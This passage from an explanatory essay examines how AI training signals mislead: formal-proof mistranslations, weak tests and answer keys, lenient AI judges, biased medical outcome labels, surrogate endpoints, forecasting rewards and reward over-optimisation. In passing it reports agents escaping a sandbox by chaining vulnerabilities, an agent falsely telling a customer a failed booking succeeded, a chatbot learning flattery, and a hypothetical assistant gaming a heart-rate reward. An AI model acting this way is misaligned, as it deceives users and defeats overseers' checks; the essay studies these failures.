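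Lean reads "f 1/2" as f(1)/2, which changes the problem. f(1) is c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …, which counts how many of the c's are 1. There must be infinitely many, because any finite sum of powers of 2/3 is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3, and no such fraction equals 3/2. Lean gives a sum that grows without limit the value 0, so "f 1/2" is 0, which is rational, and the formal statement is false although the original theorem is true. Maestro disproved 22 such targets across five benchmarks. Most were translation errors, but one was already wrong in the mathematical paper it came from.

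A mistranslation that turns a true statement into a false one mostly wastes effort, since a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. Making a false claim provable is worse. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for the company Runtime Verification, describes a test in which researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 5 × 9, or 45. The translator declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51.

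Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level statements to compile, meaning that Lean could read them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Having the AI check its own translations may not be enough. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposing bigger changes to the proofs until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and check it again if attempts to prove it keep failing.

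### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

In software, a formal proof can add a lot to testing, but it can also leave a lot out. Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a project with the company Theorem in which Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries. A fuzz test can show only that a library didn't crash on the inputs tried. Claude proved that the test programs wouldn't crash on any input under 64 megabytes, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof checker, accepted the proofs. Since 64 megabytes is about 500 million bits, there are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, and a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

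EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the proofs, which cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. They assume a model of a computer with a fixed amount of memory, Linux, a program that does one thing at a time and a RISC-V processor, which most phones and laptops don't have. They also don't cover other kinds of bug, so an image library that displayed every photograph upside down without crashing would satisfy the theorem. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that you need to have a property before you can verify it.

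The proof must also be about the program that people run. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of Etcd's algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself. Across leading AI systems, such formal models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on how well they matched the real code.

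In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by working from the machine code itself. Their AI agents proved security properties of the software library behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service, without changing its code. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. That is only about one line for every 250 in the proofs, but an error in those lines could make the proofs irrelevant.

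### Software tests and answer keys

Most AI-written code is tested rather than proved correct. Suppose a model writes a function to identify leap years, and the tests try 2023 and 2024. A function that approves every year divisible by 4 will pass, but it will be wrong about 2100. More tests would catch this error, but Kang and Kim explain why testing can't rule out errors in general. One bad input is enough to show that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none means ruling out errors on every input, which an incomplete set of tests can't do. Testing every state of a computer is possible in principle because there are finitely many, but 300 bits of memory already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

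A proof can cover every case without checking each one. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step will never show 7, because it starts even and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. Programmers call a property that always holds in this way an invariant. Kang and Kim contrast this kind of proof with the isolated environment in which OpenAI ran its agents in July 2026. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown vulnerabilities.

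SWE-bench is a popular benchmark of real problems from software projects. A model's patch counts as a solution if it passes the developers' tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed when they fixed the problem, and so significantly overestimated models' performance. The researchers also built a tool that generates tests on which a model's patch and the developers' patch behave differently. A problem can have several acceptable solutions, so a difference doesn't prove that the model's patch is wrong, but when the researchers examined the patches that differed, they found that some had passed the benchmark despite being incorrect.

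Answer keys also often reject correct work. If the key is 1/4 and the program compares characters, a model that writes 0.25 fails. A developer can loosen the comparison, for instance by accepting any number within 0.01 of the key, but then 0.33 passes when the answer is exactly 1/3. Answer keys can't detect a mistake in the working that leads to the right answer, because they cover only the last line. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct.

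The answer key itself may be wrong, in which case matching it doesn't show that an answer is right. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited a benchmark in which a model has to write a formal specification for a piece of code and prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Of the 161 entries, 81 were flawed. In seven runs, the checker accepted a proof of equivalence on a flawed entry. In three of these, the model's specification reproduced the error in the reference, and in two more it reused a faulty definition that came with the problem. In the other two, no program could have satisfied either specification on some inputs, so the equivalence was true but vacuous.

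An answer key is a human label written down in advance. If it is wrong, training steers a better-informed model away from the truth, even when a program makes the comparison. Silver and Sutton object to human raters for the same reason.

### How many passing answers are right?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 10% of them right. The verifier passes every right answer and only 5% of wrong ones. That sounds like an excellent verifier, but 100 right answers pass along with 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so the share of passing answers that are right is

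100 / (100 + 45) ≈ 69%

The share depends heavily on how often the model is right to begin with:

| Right answers before checking | Right answers among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |

The same verifier is therefore much less trustworthy on problems the model can rarely solve, which are the ones where developers most want the model to discover something new. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong answer will pass. If a model submits 100 different wrong answers, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

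AI judges can do far worse than 5%. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, had a small language model judge 62 customer-service conversations in which an AI agent was supposed to carry out a request, such as changing a flight. A program checked whether the agent had left the database in the correct state, and by that test the agent succeeded in 10 conversations and failed in 52. With a standard set of instructions, the judge passed 9 of the failures and only 2 of the successes. So 2 of the 11 conversations it passed, or 18%, were real successes, hardly better than the 16% expected from picking conversations at random.

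In one of those conversations, the booking system returned an error because the payment amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had gone through. The judge passed the conversation with high confidence.

Quinn and colleagues then rewrote the judge's instructions automatically, using other conversations whose outcomes they knew. The new version passed 6 of the 52 failures instead of 9. That is a third fewer, though they describe it as roughly half as many, and the difference is three conversations. The two versions did not differ significantly in their overall agreement with the truth. A judge that failed every conversation would have been right 84% of the time, more often than either version, although useless for finding good work. The experiment used one small model, and stronger ones may well judge better. Finding out requires comparing their verdicts with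 known outcomes, which are hard to get in most of the cases where developers use AI judges.

### When the formal statement is the real target

In mathematics, the formal statement to be proved is often the same as what people want to know. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. People have wanted to know whether this is true since the seventeenth century, and it can be stated formally in a few lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof, which Claude wrote in Lean in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true, as long as the checker is sound and the formal statement matches Fermat's.

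The same is true of many new results. OpenAI's catalogue of October 2026 contains more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, many of them with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes another release. That release lists its main results so clearly that someone checking the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. For a question like Fermat's, then, a sound checker's verdict isn't meaningfully a proxy.

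This works because mathematicians had already agreed on exactly what they wanted to know. They often also want to understand why a theorem is true, and a proof of 13 million lines may not explain that. A developer may also train a model on proofs hoping it will reason better about medicine or law. Accepted proofs are a proxy for that goal, even when each proof is certain to be correct.

Proving that the health assistant gives good advice would require a formal definition of good health advice, and people would disagree about that definition for the same reasons they disagree about the reward. If the definition were a lower resting heart rate in a mathematical model of the body, even a flawless checker could certify advice to take the beta blocker.

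## Are real-world outcomes the final standard?

If two physicians disagree about a piece of advice, they can settle the matter by seeing what happens to the patient. A recorded outcome, such as a death, a sale or an election result, comes after the action and needs no judge, so it avoids the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton object to. It can also include side effects that nobody thought to look for. But it covers only what happened in the circumstances of the time, and people often want to know what would happen in different ones.

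### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s effort to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

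The researchers also ran a program that learned rules people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because these patients usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, although nobody could inspect it to check.

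Suppose asthmatics get intensive care and 8% of them die, though 20% would die with ordinary care. Other patients get ordinary care, and 11% of them die. The records will show death rates of 8% for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else, and a model that reproduces these figures is predicting correctly. But a hospital that uses the model to decide who can go home will send the asthmatics home first, taking away the care that kept their death rate low.

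The physicians wanted to know about deaths under equal care, which no hospital records. Tal calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between the variable decision makers have in mind and the one the labels represent. He points out that there is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. Target specification bias differs from recording errors, such as a clerk entering a death as a survival, and from label bias, such as a patient being labelled "healthy" because a test missed a tumour. More careful clerks and better tests would reduce those two faults, but they wouldn't show how asthma affects deaths under equal care. Data on more patients from the same hospital wouldn't help either, because its physicians would keep treating asthmatics as they do now.

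If a manager wants to know how many deaths to expect next year under current practice, 8% is the right figure for asthmatics, and one could fairly defend it by saying that machine learning is only supposed to predict what will actually happen. That defence doesn't help a physician deciding whether to admit someone.

The team chose the simpler model, in which each fact about a patient has a visible weight. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight and change its sign. They could also have repaired the neural network, for instance by deleting the asthma entry from the data, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home.

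Such patterns are common. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that in pneumonia records from 1989, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. They also studied three decades of intensive care at a single hospital. In all three datasets, patients with severely high blood sodium died less often than patients with mildly high sodium, apparently because doctors treated severe cases more aggressively. A similar effect for creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, grew stronger as treatment improved, so better medicine can make death records a worse guide to who is dangerously ill.

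### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

The pneumonia patients all had outcomes, even if they received different care, but in other settings some outcomes don't exist. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of judges who decide which defendants to release before trial. We can find out whether a defendant fails to appear in court only if the judge released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

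Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge releases 40 of them, partly because their relatives came to the hearing, and 4 of the 40 later miss their court date, so the recorded failure rate is 10%. If 30 of the 60 detained defendants would also have missed court, the true rate for the whole group is 34%. An algorithm trained on the records would treat all 100 as low-risk, and a test on the same records would seem to confirm it.

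Without further assumptions, we know only that the rate for all 100 lies between 4%, if none of the detained defendants would have failed to appear, and 64%, if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) works out what researchers can conclude when a judge has information that the algorithm lacks. To get a single answer instead of a range, it must assume that the records include everything relevant to the decision and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the assumption about release is rarely reasonable. For example, if every judge detains defendants who have announced that they will flee, the data will contain no outcomes for them.

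Medicine has a version of this problem called "verification bias." Doctors usually order a definitive test only for patients they already suspect are ill, so an estimate of how well a cheaper test works may not apply to anyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical work on this bias back to 1983.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage here, because the learner can try actions that people avoided and observe the results. The health assistant could recommend the gym to a random half of its users and compare them with the rest. But the outcomes that would do most to correct the existing data are often unethical to produce. For example, a hospital should not withhold intensive care from a random half of its asthmatics to find out how they do without it.

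### When cost stands in for illness

A recorded outcome can also differ from the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy, in the narrow sense, for how sick they were, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more.

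The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients were less likely to receive treatment, so they were sicker than white patients with the same costs. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, health systems automatically selected patients who scored in the 97th percentile or above. At that score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

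The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this reduced the bias by more than 80%. The 46.5% figure comes from the earlier calculation, not from the new label.

Ordinary checks would probably have missed the error, which was to treat the use of care as the need for it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity because it reliably measures how much care people use.

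The better label still depends on access to care, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. To measure need, researchers would have to know which conditions doctors would have found if everyone had seen a doctor equally often, so some target specification bias remains.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

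Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome patients care about, so they measure an earlier one, called a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Resting heart rate is a surrogate endpoint in the health assistant's reward.

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with frequent irregular beats were more likely to die, and the drugs reduced those beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by giving either a drug or a placebo to patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. In the main comparison, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) died over an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

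CAST is strong evidence for Silver and Sutton's view that consequences should overrule expert opinion. But the regular heartbeat was also a physical consequence of the treatment, and doctors could measure it accurately. A reward based on it would have taught a learner to prescribe the drugs.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can replace the true endpoint in a trial. He required that a test for whether a treatment has no effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether it has no effect on the true endpoint. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, gives his main condition as

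λ_T(t | S(t), Z) = λ_T(t | S(t))

Here T is the true endpoint, such as death, and λ_T is the rate at which it occurs at time t among patients who haven't yet reached it. S(t) is the surrogate's history up to that time, and Z is the treatment. The condition means that once we know the surrogate's history, knowing the treatment doesn't change our estimate of the patient's risk. The surrogate must also predict the endpoint, so that

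λ_T(t | S(t)) ≠ λ_T(t)

Finally, a treatment that changes the surrogate must change the average risk of the true endpoint.

Irregular heartbeats predicted death, but the main condition requires that a patient whose heart beats regularly because of a drug face the same risk as one whose heart beats regularly without it. If that had been true in CAST, the patients taking the drugs should have died at a lower rate. The drugs evidently affected survival through some other effect, and we now know that they trigger dangerous heart rhythms. The health assistant's reward fails in the same way when a user takes a beta blocker.

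Prentice's condition is hard to meet and hard to check. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since hardly any treatment works entirely through one measurable channel. Researchers often test it by checking whether the treatment's effect on the true endpoint remains statistically significant after adjusting for the surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists this test among its criteria. But in a small trial, a surrogate may pass only because there are too few patients to detect the remaining effect.

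Researchers now tend to judge a surrogate by comparing many trials. If the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved survival most, the surrogate is more credible for the next similar treatment. Germany's institute for assessing treatments, IQWiG, has asked for a correlation of at least 0.85 between the effects on the surrogate and on survival, even at the lower end of the margin of error. The US Food and Drug Administration is more permissive for serious diseases. It can approve a drug based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, then require further trials to confirm it.

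*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* is a checklist for reporting trials that rely on surrogates. It describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". One alternative it lists requires that a treatment affect the true outcome only if it has also affected the surrogate. All of these methods need data on the true outcome, so a surrogate can save time in a new trial only because researchers waited for that outcome in earlier ones.

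### How far to follow a breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows that a single action can have many outcomes. Gommers and colleagues reported its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. About 106,000 women had mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. The radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

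We can use these percentages to compare the numbers of cancers. For every 100 cancers in the ordinary group, radiologists found about 74 at screening, and the other 26 came to light later. A 12% reduction would leave about 23 in an AI group of the same size. If those 23 are the 19.5% that screening missed, it must have found

23 × 80.5 / 19.5 ≈ 95

Radiologists using AI found about 21 more cancers at screening, but only about 3 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the other 18 may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught in time. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The higher detection rate alone therefore doesn't show how many patients benefited.

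| Outcome | Roughly when it is known | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | Weeks | Whether finding them helped |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | Two years | Whether fewer women die |
| Deaths from breast cancer | A decade or more | Whether treatment did harm in other ways |
| Deaths from any cause | A decade or more | How well the women lived |

The outcomes lower in the table are closer to what women want from screening, but they are much harder to learn from. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 women would die of breast cancer within ten years, and AI would cut those deaths by a tenth. With 53,000 women in each half of the trial, we would expect about 159 deaths without AI and 143 with it. Chance alone would typically make two such counts differ by about 17, or √(159 + 143), more than the expected difference of 16, so even this very large trial probably couldn't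 detect the benefit.

It would also be difficult to say what caused each death, because surgery, drugs and several later screenings come between the mammogram and the death. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect of using AI, but they still can't tell which readings of which images saved someone. A learning system needs that kind of detail to improve its readings. Developers therefore have a good reason to train on detection, even though it is a surrogate, and to use the later outcomes to check whether the surrogate is reliable.

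### Training on resolved forecasts

Forecasting seems to avoid many of these difficulties. If a model predicts whether a candidate will win an election, the result is exactly what people wanted to know, and it usually arrives within months. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. Its reward was

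−(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Without the minus sign, this is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It encourages honesty. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an average score of 0.21, while 50% would score 0.25 and 100% would score 0.30.

The researchers added 100,000 computer-generated questions, averaged seven runs, and got a score of 0.190 on new questions. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202, and Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151. A standard training method rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which hides how large the penalty for a confident mistake is. Under that method, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. One model gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the rescaling, the share of extreme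 forecasts fell to 7.9%, though some answers became gibberish.

Later work confirms that models can learn forecasting from outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a larger model's score from 0.247 to 0.179 on human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They also halved its calibration error, the typical gap between how often it expected events to happen and how often they did. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search for its own evidence, with market prices hidden. Training reduced its calibration error by 31%, and its score of 0.254 was slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model. However, answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than either model.

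Even a perfectly recorded outcome contains little information about a forecast. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster gains 0.07 on the other whenever the event happens and loses 0.13 whenever it doesn't. The average advantage is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The typical variation from question to question is about 0.09, so it takes more than 300 questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) measured the effect of this noise using arithmetic problems with answers between 0 and 100. For an answer of 70, the researchers gave the model only a random yes or no, with a 70% chance of yes. Training on the actual number worked better by about four standard deviations.

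Developers can get more frequent feedback by training on market prices, which change every day. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, says this reduces variance and adds bias, because prices are less random than outcomes but include traders' mistakes. *AlphaBet* (2026) still uses outcomes, but scores forecasts made on several earlier dates against each one. This gives the learner more practice on each event without increasing the number of events.

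### Who decides what happened?

An outcome can train a model only after someone has recorded it. On Polymarket, each question has a written rule about what counts as the event. Once the event is over, someone proposes an answer, which becomes final unless someone else disputes it. Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, counted 558 disputes among about 140,000 events, or 0.4%.

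One prediction market question, on which people traded more than $200 million, was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. The token holders voted that it wasn't. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes another case, in which officials declared two players winners of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship but the market could accept only one. According to the same paper, people who own a lot of tokens can sway the votes. The disagreements in these cases were about how to turn an event into a yes or a no, which is a human label, and not about what Zelenskyy wore or how the chess games ended.

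AI systems now do much of this work. In *Future-as-Label*, a separate language model read later news and decided whether each event had happened. Turtel and colleagues argue that this model's mistakes add noise but can't reward forecasts for appealing to it, because it never sees them. This precaution is sound, but the mistakes could still all be in the same direction. The researchers also discarded questions that the second model couldn't settle with confidence, which is another form of selective labels, because the forecaster learned only from events that the news reported clearly.

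The error rate seems tolerable so far. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert check 100 questions that AI agents had resolved, and the agents were wrong about 4. Three of the 100 had no valid answer, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

The need for a quick, clear answer also affects which questions developers ask. Afifi and colleagues used questions that resolved within 7 to 90 days. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model every day on questions due to resolve the next day, and leaves out any whose answer it can't find. Most people would think it more important to know whether a pension reform will reduce poverty in thirty years, but that answer will come too late to train a model this week.

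Tal's problem also affects forecasts when people use them to make decisions. Suppose a model learns from records of which dams failed within a year of an inspection. Engineers quickly repair dams with large cracks, so those dams may fail less often than dams with small ones. The model would then correctly predict that a dam with large cracks will probably survive the year. An official who cancelled the repairs because of that prediction would make the same mistake as a hospital that sent its asthmatics home.

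## What happens to a signal when a learner is trained on it?

A learner trained on a signal changes in whatever way makes that signal larger, so a correction that worked before training may not keep working. The learner may produce more of what the signal already overrates, as when the health assistant recommends beta blockers. If it can affect the equipment or people behind the signal, it may also corrupt the readings, for instance by persuading a user to lend the wristband to a fitter friend. By contrast, when a technician calibrates a hospital thermometer in a stirred bath, the water doesn't get hotter because the thermometer reads high, so the technician can expect this week's correction to work next week.

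### Picking the highest scores

Suppose each of a chatbot's answers has a true quality, which is the target, and a reward model gives it a score:

score = target + error

Suppose the score is the sum of the target and an independent error, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 4 probably has both a high target value and a positive error. Because the two vary equally, the best estimate splits the score evenly between them, so the expected target value is 2.

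A developer who treated the score as the answer's quality would be wrong by 2 points on average, but halving every score corrects for this, however many answers the developer chooses from. If the chatbot writes 1,000 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that score will average about 4.6 and the answer's quality about 2.3. Choosing directly by quality would give an average of 3.2, so the errors in the score lower the quality of the chosen answer, but choosing from more answers always raises the expected quality.

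This changes if large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. Imagine that one answer in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its score. A score of 4 still implies a target of about 2, because answers with the bug rarely score so low. But a score of 10 almost certainly comes from the bug, and its expected target is 0. Choosing from more answers now helps only up to a point:

| Answers to choose from | Average target of the highest-scoring answer |
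|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 |

The bug is a crude example of a heavy-tailed error. With a smoother heavy-tailed error, and a target that still follows a bell curve, the expected value of the target eventually falls back towards the average as the score rises. The very highest scores are then almost no evidence of quality. A developer could in principle calibrate for this too, but would need many examples with extreme scores, which are rare until someone starts looking for them.

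### When training changes the errors

Training a chatbot on ratings changes how it writes, unlike using them only to choose among its answers. Rating errors with a repeatable cause build up during training, while random ones tend to average out. If an answer scored well because a rater clicked the wrong button, rewarding it does little lasting harm, since nothing in the answer will make the next rater misclick. But if it scored well because it was flattering, the chatbot can flatter again, as GPT-4o did in 2025.

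Suppose training raises the average error from 0 to 3 and leaves the target unchanged. A score of 4 is now only 1 point above average, and splitting that point evenly gives

expected target = (4 − 3) / 2 = 0.5

The old correction still gives 2, which is now 1.5 points too high for every answer, so the calibration is no longer valid. Training favours changes that raise the score, whereas a ward thermometer that reads high after a fall doesn't lead nurses to drop thermometers more often.

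If training had instead raised the average target by 3 and left the errors unchanged, the scores would have had exactly the same average and spread, but a score of 4 would have implied a target of 3 + (4 − 3) / 2, or 3.5. A developer who sees the average score rise by 3 therefore needs other evidence about the target to know whether the answers have become much better or much more flattering.

### Experiments on over-optimisation

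Gao and colleagues (2022) ran the classic experiments on this drift in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained a second reward model on the gold model's choices, and then optimised a language model's answers against the second model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the second model's score kept rising. The curves changed so smoothly with the second model's size that the researchers could predict the peak gold score.

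They measured how far the language model had moved by its KL divergence from the original, a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. For choosing the best of n answers, the divergence is at most about

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. Before its peak, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of K.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons, they find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

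√(min(ln M, K))

Their theory treats the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve. A learner that stays within a divergence of K can improve by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For K = 5.9, the limit is 3.4, slightly more than the 3.2 gained by picking the best of 1,000 answers directly by quality. The limit on data has a similar explanation, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and the learner can't do better on average than choosing the best of those.

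In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula fitted very well, with an R² of 97% to 99%. It implies that more data helps surprisingly little. Leaving aside constants, doubling the improvement from 1,000 comparisons requires quadrupling the logarithm, which takes 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons. It also implies that a developer should let the model move further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

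In both sets of experiments, the supposed target was the score of another reward model, called the gold model. This made the target easy to measure, but a gold model has its own errors about what people want. If it scores flattery too highly, a learner could follow it perfectly and still get worse by the users' standards.

### Errors that help

Some errors in a reward do no damage, and a few speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse the common method in which each reward counts relative to the average. In their simplest case, the push that training gives towards an answer is

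probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and the correct rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1 respectively. The average reward is −0.44. The push towards an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, for the mediocre one. The model soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, and it can take an extremely long time to switch to the excellent one. If someone wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer is above average, and the model moves straight towards it.

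An error usually does no harm if the bad answer's reward stays below average, because training still steers the model away from that answer. Errors about answers the model almost never gives also make little difference, but Shang and colleagues prove this only for a limited period of training. The longer the training, the rarer the answer must be at the start for the proof to apply, and the required probability shrinks exponentially. If the health assistant initially suggests a beta blocker once in a million conversations, the inflated reward for that suggestion may not matter for a while, but the proof stops applying after enough training.

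Shang and colleagues also trained four language models with 13 different reward models. A reward model's ordinary accuracy at predicting preferences was a poor guide to which one would work best. A version of accuracy that ignored errors that were probably harmless was usually a better guide, but its correlation with the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

In another experiment, a model had to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model than the other, giving half the reward for each sometimes taught it only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. Partial credit measured the model's performance in more detail but was worse for training, so how accurately a signal measures the target does not by itself determine how well a learner improves by training on it.

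### Means mistaken for ends

Learning from people's choices can introduce an error that is much more dangerous than its size suggests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables, when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

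Standard methods of learning a reward from people's choices can easily mistake a step that merely leads to something good for one that is good in itself. They assume that people compare two sequences of events by the rewards in each, but people may also consider what they expect to happen next.

The paper uses an example with three states to show how much harm this can do. An ordinary state has a reward of 0, an unpleasant intermediate step has −1, and the goal has, say, 100. After reaching the goal, the learner returns to the ordinary state, where it typically spends 100 steps before it can get back to the intermediate one. A learner that keeps repeating this cycle earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

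Now suppose the reward model gives the intermediate step 5 points, because people saw it as the way to the goal. Going round appears to earn 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but staying at the intermediate step appears to earn 5 per step, so the learner stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible, even though the reward model was right about the other two states and still ranked the goal far above the intermediate step.

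This result depends on a goal that the learner can rarely reach and an intermediate step that it can repeat at will. Marklund and colleagues prove it only for their example, though they expect the same problem in more realistic settings. The health assistant's reward has a similar fault, even without a reward model. A lower heart rate is only a means to better health, and a user can lower it every day with a pill.

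### Why competence can make things worse

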